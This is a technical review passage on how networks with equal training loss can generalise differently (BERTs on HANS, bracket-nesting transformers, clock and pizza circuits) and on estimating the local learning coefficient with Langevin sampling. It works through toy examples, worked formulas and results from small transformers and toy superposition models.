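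Among the two-layer and three-layer models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the omitted strings. But 32% of the models that scored above 50% had no such head. Li and colleagues also compared three ways of predicting which models would nest. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting one, so guessing would score 0.5.

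| Information used | New runs with familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of the attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Inspecting attention predicted behaviour, but someone who had already tested other runs with the same settings could predict it better without looking inside the model. Inspection became useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new. The general statistics, which made no reference to nesting, did slightly better than the hand-made test. This suggests that the hierarchical heads are only one of several traces of the rule.

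The heads that predict nesting do not always cause it. Li and colleagues forced all attention to be uniform, which removes any preference for violations. Models with heads that consistently favoured violations on the omitted strings then nested less. But models with another type of hierarchical head, which switches its preference according to how the string ends, nested more, so this type interferes with nesting even though it is correlated with it. The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 points on average, so a test on those strings would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

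Li and colleagues repeated the prediction with 79 small language models that turn English statements into questions. In training, the first auxiliary verb is always the main one, so "move the first" and "move the main one" give the same result. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule begins the question with "Doesn't" and the second with "Does". The models had the same architecture and settings, and differed essentially only in their random choices. All 79 had perfect accuracy on sentences like those in training, but they split into groups that favoured one rule or the other.

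Fifty-nine models had a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary. The reported success rates imply that about 45 of these 59 favoured the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The difference is real but modest, and disabling the heads left the models' choices essentially unchanged. These models have about 19 million weights and a vocabulary of 71 tokens, so the results apply only loosely to the large language models in use in 2026.

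### Barriers between models that use different cues

If models rely on different cues, can one move between them in weight space without raising the loss? Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this on the 100 BERTs from McCoy and colleagues. They took the five best and five worst models on the HANS pairs that defeat the word-overlap shortcut and computed the MNLI loss along the straight line between each pair. For models θ₁ and θ₂, the height of the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

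L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂).

Lines between two good or two bad models had little or no barrier, but lines between a good and a bad model usually crossed a high one. Juneja and colleagues then sorted all the models into two clusters using only barriers in the MNLI loss. A model's cluster predicted its HANS performance far better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Models in the smaller cluster treated sentences as unordered collections of words, while those in the larger one made some use of grammar but relied on other shortcuts. Models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions formed similar clusters, and those near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as training continued.

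*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting the BERTs by HANS performance as essentially equivalent to sorting them by connectivity. Juneja and colleagues are more cautious. They found that models near the border between the two clusters behave a little like models in the other cluster, and that the clusters also differ in their ordinary MNLI scores. So the clusters are not a clean example of equal loss, and a careful enough standard test might partly separate them.

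In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) define two models as using similar mechanisms if the same changes to the input leave both models' outputs unchanged. They argue that two models use dissimilar mechanisms if no straight line of low loss connects them. They also find that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove a model's reliance on a misleading cue.

A barrier can appear between two models just because their neurons are in a different order. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. Swapping its two neurons gives the same function, but halfway along the straight line between the two weight settings, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every x. A barrier is therefore informative only after corresponding neurons are matched. The BERTs all started from the same weights, so accidental reordering is unlikely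 to explain their barriers.

A low-loss path between two models is not evidence that they will agree on new inputs, although a barrier can be evidence that they differ. The converse of the claim by Lubana and colleagues is false in the two-weight model, where a straight line of zero loss joins the settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) even though each ignores the input that the other uses. Bent paths of low loss also join image classifiers that make different mistakes. Even within one BERT cluster, the HANS loss improved partway between two bad models while the MNLI loss stayed low, so the function was changing along the path.

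### The same answers by different computations

Two networks can also agree on every relevant input and still compute their answers differently. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms, the clock and the pizza, that networks learn for addition modulo p. Both algorithms place the numbers 0 to p − 1 around several circles. On each circle, a number a has the angle θₐ = 2πka/p, where k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle.

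The clock algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines, using identities such as cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so finding the line gives the sum. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)|, so it gives weak evidence of the sum when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle.

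Take p = 53 and k = 1. The pairs 13 + 13 and 0 + 26 have the same sum, so the clock gives them the same output. For the pizza, the midpoint is at distance 1 from the centre for the first pair but only 0.03 for the second. Adding a second circle with k = 2 solves this problem, because the distance for 0 + 26 is 0.998 there. With enough circles, both algorithms answer all 2,809 questions correctly. If the output is just the chosen answer, they are the same function and differ only in how they compute it. If the output includes the probabilities, the functions also differ slightly, because the pizza's probabilities depend on the difference between the two numbers.

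*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is about transformers that predict the next symbol in strings of properly nested brackets of several types. The natural solution tracks which brackets are still open, and earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues prove that many other attention patterns work equally well.

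They argue that inserting matched pairs, such as "()", should not affect later predictions, however many there are. The second layer of the transformer adds up contributions from earlier brackets, so a nonzero contribution from each pair would eventually outweigh everything else. The contributions of the opening and closing brackets must therefore cancel. For them to cancel at every position in the string, the ratio between the attention on an opening bracket and the attention on its matching closing bracket must stay the same. Given a suitable first layer, optimal prediction requires essentially nothing else of the attention.

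Uniform attention satisfies it with a ratio of 1. If each opening bracket contributes a vector and the matching closing bracket contributes its negative, the sum contains only the brackets that are still open, which is enough to determine which closing bracket may come next. A model like this and one that attends only to the last open bracket can make the same predictions on every properly nested string, although they compute them differently. The proof does not guarantee that they agree on badly nested strings.

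In experiments, trained models with at least 97% accuracy had varied attention patterns, and most did not resemble the natural solution. These models were not perfect, so they also differed as functions. Those whose attention came closer to the balance condition tended to generalise better, and adding a penalty for imbalance improved performance on longer strings. The theorem also helps explain why Li and colleagues found models that followed the nesting rule without a hierarchical head, since nearly uniform attention can implement it too.

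### The case for convergence

In 2024, Huh and colleagues made the best-known case that training leaves much less freedom than these examples suggest. They argued that as networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even when one network learns from images and another from text. One of their explanations is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so each additional task leaves fewer to choose from. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite this work for the idea that the algorithms networks learn may reflect the structure of the world rather than accidents of a particular model. They also cite work by Chughtai and colleagues as a reason for doubt.

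Some of the strongest evidence that models with equal scores often behave alike comes from the experiments on disagreement. All 100 BERTs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 MNLI examples and wrong on another 526. Two copies of BiT, which had seen far more images than ResNet-50, disagreed on 6% of ImageNet pictures and 25% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 16% and 51% for two copies of ResNet-50. In the bracket task, every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned to count. McCoy, Juneja, Li and their colleagues also chose test inputs on which they expected models to differ, so their results overstate how often copies would disagree on typical new inputs.

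Part of the conflict arises because the two sides used different inputs. Models can represent ordinary inputs similarly and still give different answers on inputs for which training left the answer undetermined. Models can also use the same representation differently. Every version of the two-weight model receives the same x₁ and x₂, and only the weights on them differ. Two copies of a larger network may score as very similar because both represent the same two cues, even though one relies on the first cue and the other on the second. Theiss and colleagues even constructed networks that have almost identical similarity tables but compute different functions.

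The argument about many tasks can also explain why both bodies of evidence exist. One training example with inputs (1, −1) would determine both weights in the two-weight model, and even a few of the omitted strings would give the two bracket rules different losses. More varied training data should therefore make copies behave alike where the data distinguish between possible solutions. This reasoning doesn't apply to cues that still agree throughout a much larger dataset. The results for BiT are consistent with this, because its copies agreed more often overall but still varied on some distortions.

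Researchers could test this directly by separately training many large models to closely matched loss on the same data. They would measure how similar each pair's representations are on ordinary inputs, then check whether the most similar pairs also agree on inputs where the cues they are likely to use conflict. If those pairs did agree, and disagreement kept shrinking as models and datasets grew, convergence of representations would be a good reason to expect similar behaviour in new situations. If similarity rose but disagreement persisted, similar representations would be no better evidence of similar behaviour than equal scores are.

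## From 2021: Measuring degeneracy in a trained network

Nobody can yet calculate the learning coefficient of a large nonlinear network. The only known exact method is resolution of singularities, which Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, describe as intractable in general. Training also rarely stops at a global minimum, so a coefficient for the whole model may not describe the point where it stopped. Susan Wei, Murfet and colleagues brought Watanabe's theory to deep learning in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, and argued that measures of a network's complexity have to account for singularities. Lau and colleagues proposed the local learning coefficient (LLC) in 2023 and published the work in 2025. They estimate it by moving the trained weights at random and recording how much the loss rises.

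### From the volume law to an estimate

Let w* be the trained weights and L_n(w) the average loss on n training examples. The method draws weights w near w* with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours weights with low loss, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly. The second term acts as a tether of strength γ that keeps the draws close to w*. The estimate is

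nβ · (average of L_n(w) over the draws − L_n(w*)).

The volume law explains why this should equal λ. If we ignore the tether and assume a multiplicity of 1, the volume of weights whose loss is less than K above the minimum is proportional to K^λ, so the volume per unit of K is proportional to K^(λ−1). Weighting this by the density gives K^(λ−1)·exp(−nβK), which has the form of a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ therefore gives λ. The variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² also gives λ.

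Lau and colleagues derive the formula from Watanabe's result that, when β = 1/ln n, the average of n·L_n(w) has the same leading terms as the free energy. The random error from a finite dataset then shrinks only like 1/√(ln n), so going from a thousand examples to a million reduces it by less than a third. They also replace a hard boundary around w* with the tether and conjecture, without proof, that this leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable γ. Later researchers often choose β freely as well. Wang and Murfet, for example, treat both β and γ as settings.

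### Langevin sampling

Drawing directly from this density is impossible for a large network. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at w*.
2. Pick a random batch of training examples and compute the loss and its gradient on that batch.
3. Move the weights by −(ε/2)·(nβ·gradient + γ·(w − w*)), where ε is the step size.
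4. Add an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance ε to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times, discard the early losses, and average the rest.

Subtracting L_n(w*) from this average and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate. The noise pushes the weights outwards, while the gradient and the tether pull them back. The pull is strong along steep directions, so the weights stay close to w* there, but they drift along flat directions until the tether stops them.

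### A quadratic loss

The arithmetic is exact when the loss near w* is quadratic. Suppose a displacement xᵢ in direction i raises the loss by ½μᵢxᵢ², where μᵢ is the curvature. The density then splits into one bell curve per direction, with variance 1/(nβμᵢ + γ). The average rise from direction i is ½μᵢ times this variance, so the estimate is

½ · Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ).

For curvatures of 100, 1 and 0, with nβ = 10 and γ = 1, the three fractions are 1000/1001, 10/11 and 0, and half their sum is 0.954. The exact LLC is 1, because the loss constrains two directions and each contributes ½.

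A direction counts almost fully when its curvature is far above γ/(nβ), which is 0.1 here, and hardly at all when it is far below. Raising nβ to 1,000 brings the estimate to 0.9995. Raising γ to 100 instead lowers it to 0.5, although the loss has not changed. When γ is much larger still, the estimate approaches nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures, so doubling nβ doubles it. The estimate then measures average steepness, on a scale set by the user's choice of nβ and γ, rather than the number of constrained directions.

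Nearly flat directions make this a practical problem. In a hypothetical network with a million weights, 1,000 directions have curvature 100 and the rest have curvature 0.001. With γ = 1, the estimate is about 5,400 at nβ = 10 and about 45,900 at nβ = 100. The exact LLC is 500,000, because every curvature is positive. All three numbers are correct, but they measure degeneracy at different resolutions, so an estimate means little without its settings.

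The formula also links the estimate to an older measure, MacKay's effective dimension, which is the sum of μᵢ/(μᵢ + c) for some positive constant c. With c = γ/(nβ), the LLC estimate for a quadratic loss is exactly half the effective dimension. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that the effective dimension never exceeds the rank of the Hessian.

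The step size also introduces error. In a direction with curvature μ, SGLD settles at a variance of 1/(a·(1 − εa/4)) instead of 1/a, where a = nβμ + γ. For the curvature of 100, a is 1,001, so a step size of 0.001 inflates that direction's contribution from 0.50 to 0.67, and any step size above about 0.004 makes the sampler diverge. Smaller steps reduce this error but slow convergence, because after T steps from w* the variance in a direction has reached only about 1 − exp(−εaT) of its final value. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the sampler must run long enough at that step size for the gentler directions to converge.

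### Tests against known values

Furman and Lau (2024) state in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the 2023 work had recovered known values only for toy models with two weights. They tested the method on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact λ. They generated random networks, reduced about half of the weight matrices to a random lower rank, and used each network's own outputs as the training targets, so its weights were a global minimum of the loss.

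| Weights (order of magnitude) | Layer widths | Training examples | Sampling steps | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

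Furman and Lau report that the estimates matched the theoretical values at every size, including estimates that started from weights found by SGD. They plot the relative errors but don't give a summary number. Some samplers diverged because every network of a given size had to use the same step size.

The comparison also has a gap, which Furman and Lau acknowledge. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC anywhere on the minimum-loss set, while the sampler measures the LLC at one point, where it can be larger. With two 10-by-10 matrices and a true matrix of rank 2, the formula gives λ = 42. But at a minimum where one of the two matrices is invertible, changing the other can alter the product in all 100 directions, so the LLC is 50. A difference of that size would be hard to see on a logarithmic plot covering several orders of magnitude, though they also provide linear plots. Hitchcock and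 Hoogland built a stricter test that generates points with different known LLCs in the same linear network.

Furman and Lau ran two other checks on small ReLU networks. They first compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which computes gradients on all the data and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. The two samplers gave almost identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. They also rescaled adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude without changing the network's function, and the estimate stayed the same.

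That invariance depended on adjusting the sampler's step sizes. In the model that outputs a·b·x with target x, the curvature across the minimum-loss curve is 4 at (1, 1) and about 20,000 at (100, 0.01). With nβ = 10 and γ = 1, the largest stable step size is about 0.1 at the first point and 0.00002 at the second. Furman and Lau gave each layer its own step size, which they could set by hand because they knew the rescaling. In an ordinary network, the sampler has to estimate these step sizes while it runs.

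These tests show that the method works where the answer is known. Furman and Lau say that it can't be checked the same way on nonlinear networks until mathematicians derive exact values for them. This limit matters because trained image classifiers have very many nearly flat directions, where the method's settings have the most influence.

### Negative estimates and points that are not minima

The LLC is never negative, but an estimate can be if the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w*. This can easily happen if training stopped where the loss was still sloping. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) shows that the estimate is −(nβ)²g²/γ when the loss is exactly linear with slope g. In the example with curvatures 100, 1 and 0, a slope of 0.1 along the flat direction would add −1 to the estimate, changing it from 0.954 to −0.046.

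Even a slope too small to make the estimate negative can cancel part of the contribution from the curved directions. The estimate is then positive and plausible but too low, which makes the network look more degenerate than it is.

To measure a network partway through training, when its weights are still on a slope of the loss, Furman and Lau replace the true targets with the network's current outputs. This makes the current weights a global minimum. For the two-weight model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the ordinary estimate at (0, 0) with nβ = 10 and γ = 1 is −9.5. Replacing the targets changes the loss from (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² to (w₁ + w₂)², which has a curvature of 4 across its trough. The estimate becomes 0.49, the same value that the original loss gives anywhere on its line of solutions. In linear networks that learned a matrix one rank at a time, estimates made this way rose each time the training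 loss dropped.

This remedy changes what the estimate measures. The new loss stays at its minimum only if the outputs on the training inputs stay the same. The original loss may stay at its minimum even when those outputs change, for example when they are all rotated together. Neither loss depends on the outputs on other inputs.

### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues found that the step size was the most important setting. They recommend computing how often MALA would accept the sampler's steps and aiming for 90% to 95%. They write that the step size should be increased when acceptance is too low, which looks like a slip, since smaller steps raise acceptance. They suggest a γ between 1 and 10 for troublesome cases and advise discarding losses until the running loss is flat, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

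*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes three ways for the settings to fail in networks that learn from rewards:

- With a loose tether, a high nβ and small steps, the sampler simply continues training the network.
- With a loose tether, a low nβ and large steps, it wanders off to weights that perform no better than a generic policy.
- With a tight tether and a low nβ, the weights barely move, and noise swamps the small change in performance.

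The paper's final settings were nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200. With these values, a direction in a quadratic landscape would count for more than half its full value only if its curvature were above 0.2.

The number of steps can matter more than γ. Lau and colleagues also estimated the LLC of ResNet-18, an image classifier, while it trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They used γ = 1, a step size of 0.0000002 and 3,000 sampling steps. With β = 1/ln n, nβ is about 4,600. By the quadratic formula, a direction with curvature 0.01 would count for 98% of its full value once the sampler had settled. After 3,000 steps, it would count for only about 3%. A short run therefore acts like a second tether, much tighter than the one set by γ. If ResNet-18 has many such directions, the estimates mostly reflect steeper directions.

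In these experiments, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The researchers kept the sampling settings fixed within each comparison and removed the few negative or divergent results by hand. They don't know the true LLC of ResNet-18, so they rely only on comparisons between estimates. That is sensible, but comparisons can still mislead when the settings are fixed. If one training method shifts curvature from directions the sampler reaches to directions it doesn't, the estimate falls without any increase in exact degeneracy.

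Loosening the tether and running the sampler longer bring other risks. Cullen and colleagues warn that if nβ is too low, the sampler can move into a different basin, while a high nβ keeps it local but makes it move less, which makes its estimates noisier. In 2026, researchers found that standard sampling in a language model can leave the region where the theory's predictions hold.

### Noise and the proposed corrections

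Using batches adds noise to both the recorded losses and the gradients. The noise in the losses averages out over a long run, but the noise in the gradients does not, because it acts as an extra random push at every step. In the quadratic case, if the gradient in some direction has variance s² between batches, the sampling variance in that direction is too large by a factor of 1 + ε(nβ)²s²/4. With the ResNet-18 settings, this factor is about 1.01 when s is 0.1 and about 2 when s is 1.

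Cai proposes estimating λ from the variance of the loss instead of its average, following a method Imai published in 2019. The estimate is (nβ)² times the variance of L_n(w) over the draws. It doesn't use L_n(w*), so a poor baseline cannot bias it. But batch noise no longer averages out. With nβ = 10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the recorded losses would add 1 to the estimate. Cai therefore evaluates the loss on several fresh batches at each sampled point, measures the noise from how much those losses differ, and subtracts its contribution.

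Cai tried this on five training runs of small networks that classify handwritten digits. At epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the data), batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. In all five runs, the corrected estimate fell in mid-training and later rose, while the uncorrected estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100. Across four tether strengths, the corrected estimate fell and later rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of run and strength.

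The correction removes only the noise in measuring the loss, not the effects of gradient noise, step-size error or slopes. A linear slope adds (nβ)²g²/γ to the variance estimate and subtracts the same amount from the ordinary estimate. The late rise could therefore come from slopes as well as from a loss of degeneracy, so Cai treats the result as a measurement at a chosen scale, not as an LLC.

Other corrections improve the sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. The best was a form of SGLD that adjusts each weight's step size according to its recent gradients, which automates what Furman and Lau did by hand. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a sampler of this kind on transformers. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses the No-U-Turn Sampler, which follows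 long paths through weight space and stops each one when it begins to double back. Its standard form needs gradients on the full dataset, so it is poorly suited to large language models.

No theorem yet guarantees that any of these samplers works on a degenerate loss. Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that the usual proofs require the gradient to grow no faster than in proportion to distance. The loss w⁴ violates this condition. With nβ = 10 and ε = 0.01, a sampler that moves beyond about 3.2 on this loss overshoots by more at every step and never returns. Smaller steps move this point farther out but don't remove it. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient can grow even faster in deeper networks. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2026) proves new bounds on the sampling error, but assumes that the negative log-density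 curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The tether ensures this for a quadratic loss with flat directions, but not for a²b². The good results on linear networks therefore remain unexplained.

### Comparison with the Hessian

The Hessian already describes curvature, so the table compares it with the LLC on three losses to help judge whether the LLC is worth this trouble. The estimates use γ = 1.

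| Loss at its minimum | Hessian trace | Half the Hessian rank | Estimate, nβ = 10 | Estimate, nβ = 10,000 | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic with curvatures 100, 1 and 0 | 101 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a²b² at the crossing | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

The trace mostly reflects the steepest direction. The rank correctly counts the constrained directions for the quadratic, but both measures miss the constraints in w⁴ and a²b² because these losses rise more slowly than quadratically. The estimator detects these constraints, but it converges very slowly at the crossing, where the multiplicity is 2 and the error shrinks only like 1/ln(nβ). At (3, 0), on one of the arms, the estimate is already 0.50 at nβ = 10,000. The exact LLC is the same at both points, so the gap between the estimates comes entirely from the multiplicity.

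Other flatness measures add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the weights and record the rise in loss. Lau and colleagues point out that for small noise of variance σ², this rise is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. The LLC estimator instead samples weights according to the loss, so they spread further in flat directions than in steep ones. If a strong penalty keeps the samples close to the trained weights, this advantage disappears and the estimate becomes a multiple of the trace.

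The Hessian's trace takes far less computation than its rank. It can be estimated by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients. Computing the exact rank is impractical for large networks, since the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. Measuring rank also requires deciding how small an eigenvalue must be to count as zero. In the LLC estimate, γ/(nβ) plays the same role, but the cutoff is gradual.

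In the ResNet-18 experiment that varied the learning rate, each LLC estimate processed about 6.1 million images, or 123 passes through the training set. Lau and colleagues made an estimate every 1,000 training steps for 30,000 steps, so measuring the LLC took about twelve times as many image evaluations as training.

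## From 2023: Whether degeneracy changes when circuits change

An LLC estimate is one number for a network or part of one, and very different circuits could have the same number. The estimate would still be useful if it changed whenever the circuits changed, because researchers could then see that something new was forming before they knew what it was. The best place to check this is a network small enough that people can work out both its circuits and its exact LLC.

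### Six features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built such a network in 2022 to study how networks store more features than they have dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analysed a version with six features. Each training input turns on exactly one feature, at a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the six inputs into two numbers and then tries to recover all six:

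output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has two rows and six columns, and b contains a bias for each of the six outputs, so there are 18 parameters. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. When two arrows point in similar directions, turning on one feature also raises the other's output, and negative biases suppress this interference.

Chen and colleagues proved that the gradient is zero when the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. In the 6-gon, a feature at full strength produces 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at each of its two neighbours. The 5-gon's arrows are farther apart, so these values are 1.09 and 0.14, but its sixth arrow has length zero and its sixth output is always zero. A variant, the 5⁺-gon, always outputs 1/12 for the sixth feature, which is that feature's average value.

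| Arrangement | Sixth feature | Exact LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | Always outputs 0 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | Always outputs 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | Stored like the others | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

In these three cases, the LLC is half the number of directions that the loss constrains. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so it constrains at most 17 of the 18 directions, which gives an LLC of 8.5. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also move a little without raising the loss. This frees three more directions, so the LLC is 7.

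Moving those three weights changes the function the network computes but not its loss. For example, if the sixth arrow has length 0.25 and points halfway between two neighbouring arrows, and its bias is −0.3, the outputs stay the same on every training input. But when the features for both neighbouring arrows are fully on at once, which never happens in training, the sixth output is 0.17 instead of 0.

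### How the posterior and gradient descent move between polygons

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, using ten datasets per size, and sorted the samples by the number of corners their arrows formed. The sorting was unreliable below 400 examples. Between 600 and 700 examples, the posterior switched from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. This is internal model selection, since the 6-gon has a lower loss and a higher LLC. They calculated from the free energy formula that the switch should occur at about 600 examples. Using only the formula's two leading terms and the losses in the table gives about 450, but a change of a few units in the bounded terms is enough to explain the difference.

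They also trained networks with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started close to a 4-gon so that they would pass through several high-loss arrangements, and another 400 started from posterior samples for a dataset of 100 examples. The loss stayed flat for long periods at the values of the known critical points and dropped quickly between them. The estimated LLC rose in steps as the loss fell. Some estimates for the most degenerate arrangements were negative, so only their order means much.

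One common route went through variants of the 4-gon to the 5-gon and then to the 5⁺-gon. No run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although this is the main switch in the posterior. Chen and colleagues say that such a move may be possible but rare. The 5⁺-gon has the same LLC as the 6-gon but a higher loss, so it has little posterior probability. By the leading terms, it becomes more probable than the 5-gon only at about 1,600 examples. With 1,000 examples, SGD therefore moved from the 5-gon to a less probable arrangement, although the 6-gon was more probable than either.

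Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training moves from one region to another, there is some dataset size at which the posterior also switches between giving more probability to one of those regions and giving more to the other. Neither region has to be the most probable overall. Their analysis supports this for every transition they observed except two between variants of the 4-gon, where it was inconclusive.

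### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar steps in two larger models. One was a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression. In this task, each input sequence has its own hidden vector t. The model receives several pairs (x, y), where y is t·x plus noise, and has to predict y for a new x. To do well, it has to estimate t from the earlier pairs.

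They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off. They then checked what had changed in each model between boundaries.

The language model went through five stages during training. In the first it learned which tokens tend to follow which, and in the second it learned common longer phrases. In the third, some heads began to pass along information about the previous token. In the fourth, other heads used this information to find where the current token had last appeared and predict whatever had followed it there. Together these heads form the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text.

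The regression model first learned to predict zero. This is the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs, because the hidden vectors average to zero. The model then learned to use the pairs, and later specialised to the kinds of sequence in its training data. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages.

In the regression model, statistics of the Hessian did not show the clear boundaries that the LLC estimates did. Hoogland and colleagues found that most stages coincided with recognisable changes in the models, which they call preliminary evidence of a link. The word "drives" in their title implies causation, but the timing is equally consistent with a new circuit causing the change in degeneracy, or with the same change in the weights producing both.

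### Does gradient descent behave like the posterior?

The polygons give the best evidence that the two are related, because the same critical points explain where the posterior concentrates and where training slows down. This is expected, because the posterior is higher in regions where the loss is low and flat, and gradient descent takes small steps where the gradient is small.

The theory explains much less about movement between regions. The posterior shifts between regions as the number of examples grows, whereas gradient descent moves between them as it takes more steps. In the polygon experiments, the dataset stayed at 1,000 examples, so the free energy formula gives a single ranking of the regions and doesn't explain why training would visit them one after another. The posterior's weighting of regions also doesn't depend on how far apart they are, but gradient descent can only follow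 the slope from its current position. Hoogland and colleagues call the connection an analogy and say that the general relationship is still not understood.

A rising LLC is also weak evidence for a Bayesian mechanism, because gradient descent can produce one by itself. Chen and colleagues review work on deep linear networks, where training moves past a series of saddles and learns the largest components of the target first. As the loss falls, the rank of the solution rises, and the mathematics of gradient descent explains this without a posterior. In the polygon runs, the starting points also made a rise likely, because they had a high loss and were very degenerate, while the known arrangements with lower loss were less degenerate.

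In some stages of the transformers' training, the LLC falls instead of rising. The leading terms of the free energy cannot explain a move to a region with both a lower loss and a lower LLC, because the posterior would have put more weight on that region at every dataset size. Hoogland and colleagues note that the lower-order terms may matter. Another possible explanation is that gradient descent took time to reach the region. Cullen and colleagues' grokking results, where the LLC fell while training accuracy hardly changed, fit this explanation.

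Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues studied the reverse of grokking in 2025, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. There a general solution appears first and later gives way to one that memorises the training tasks. Suppose the hidden number t is always 1 or −1 in training, and the noise has variance 0.25. A general solution estimates t from the pairs, while a memorising solution decides which of the two known values fits better. After a single pair with x = 1, they estimate:

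| Hidden number | Observed y | General solution | Memorising solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 1 | 0.8 | 0.999 |
| 3, never in training | 3 | 2.4 | 1 |

The memorising solution is better on the training tasks and much worse on the new one. If it also has the higher LLC, then as data accumulated the posterior would make the same switch. Internal model selection can therefore favour a solution that generalises worse.

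The posterior is a reasonable guide to which solutions a network might pass through, but a poor guide to when the network will leave one of them or whether it will reach the one with the highest posterior probability.

### Programs as points in a continuous space

In these experiments, a new circuit usually comes with a new function, so it is hard to tell which one affects the LLC. Studying programs can separate the two, because different programs can compute exactly the same function. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) does this with Turing machines. A Turing machine reads a tape one symbol at a time. For each symbol and internal state, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the next state, and the direction to move.

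A program is discrete, so there is no obvious way to change it slightly. Murfet and Troiani make small changes possible by running the program on a universal machine, which can run any other machine given that machine's table. They replace each entry in the program's table with a probability distribution over the possible values, and the universal machine draws a fresh sample every time it uses that entry. If every entry has one value with probability 1, the result is an ordinary program. Moving slightly away from that point adds a small chance that the machine reads the wrong value for particular entries.

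They also mix a little random guessing into both the model's answers and the true ones. Near a correct program, the loss then rises roughly with the square of the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over the inputs. The shape of the loss therefore depends on which misreadings still let the program answer correctly.

For example, suppose a table stores three copies of the same bit, with small probabilities a, b and c of misreading them. Three programs could all output the bit correctly when there are no errors:

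| What the program does | Probability of a wrong answer | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the first copy | a | 1/2 |
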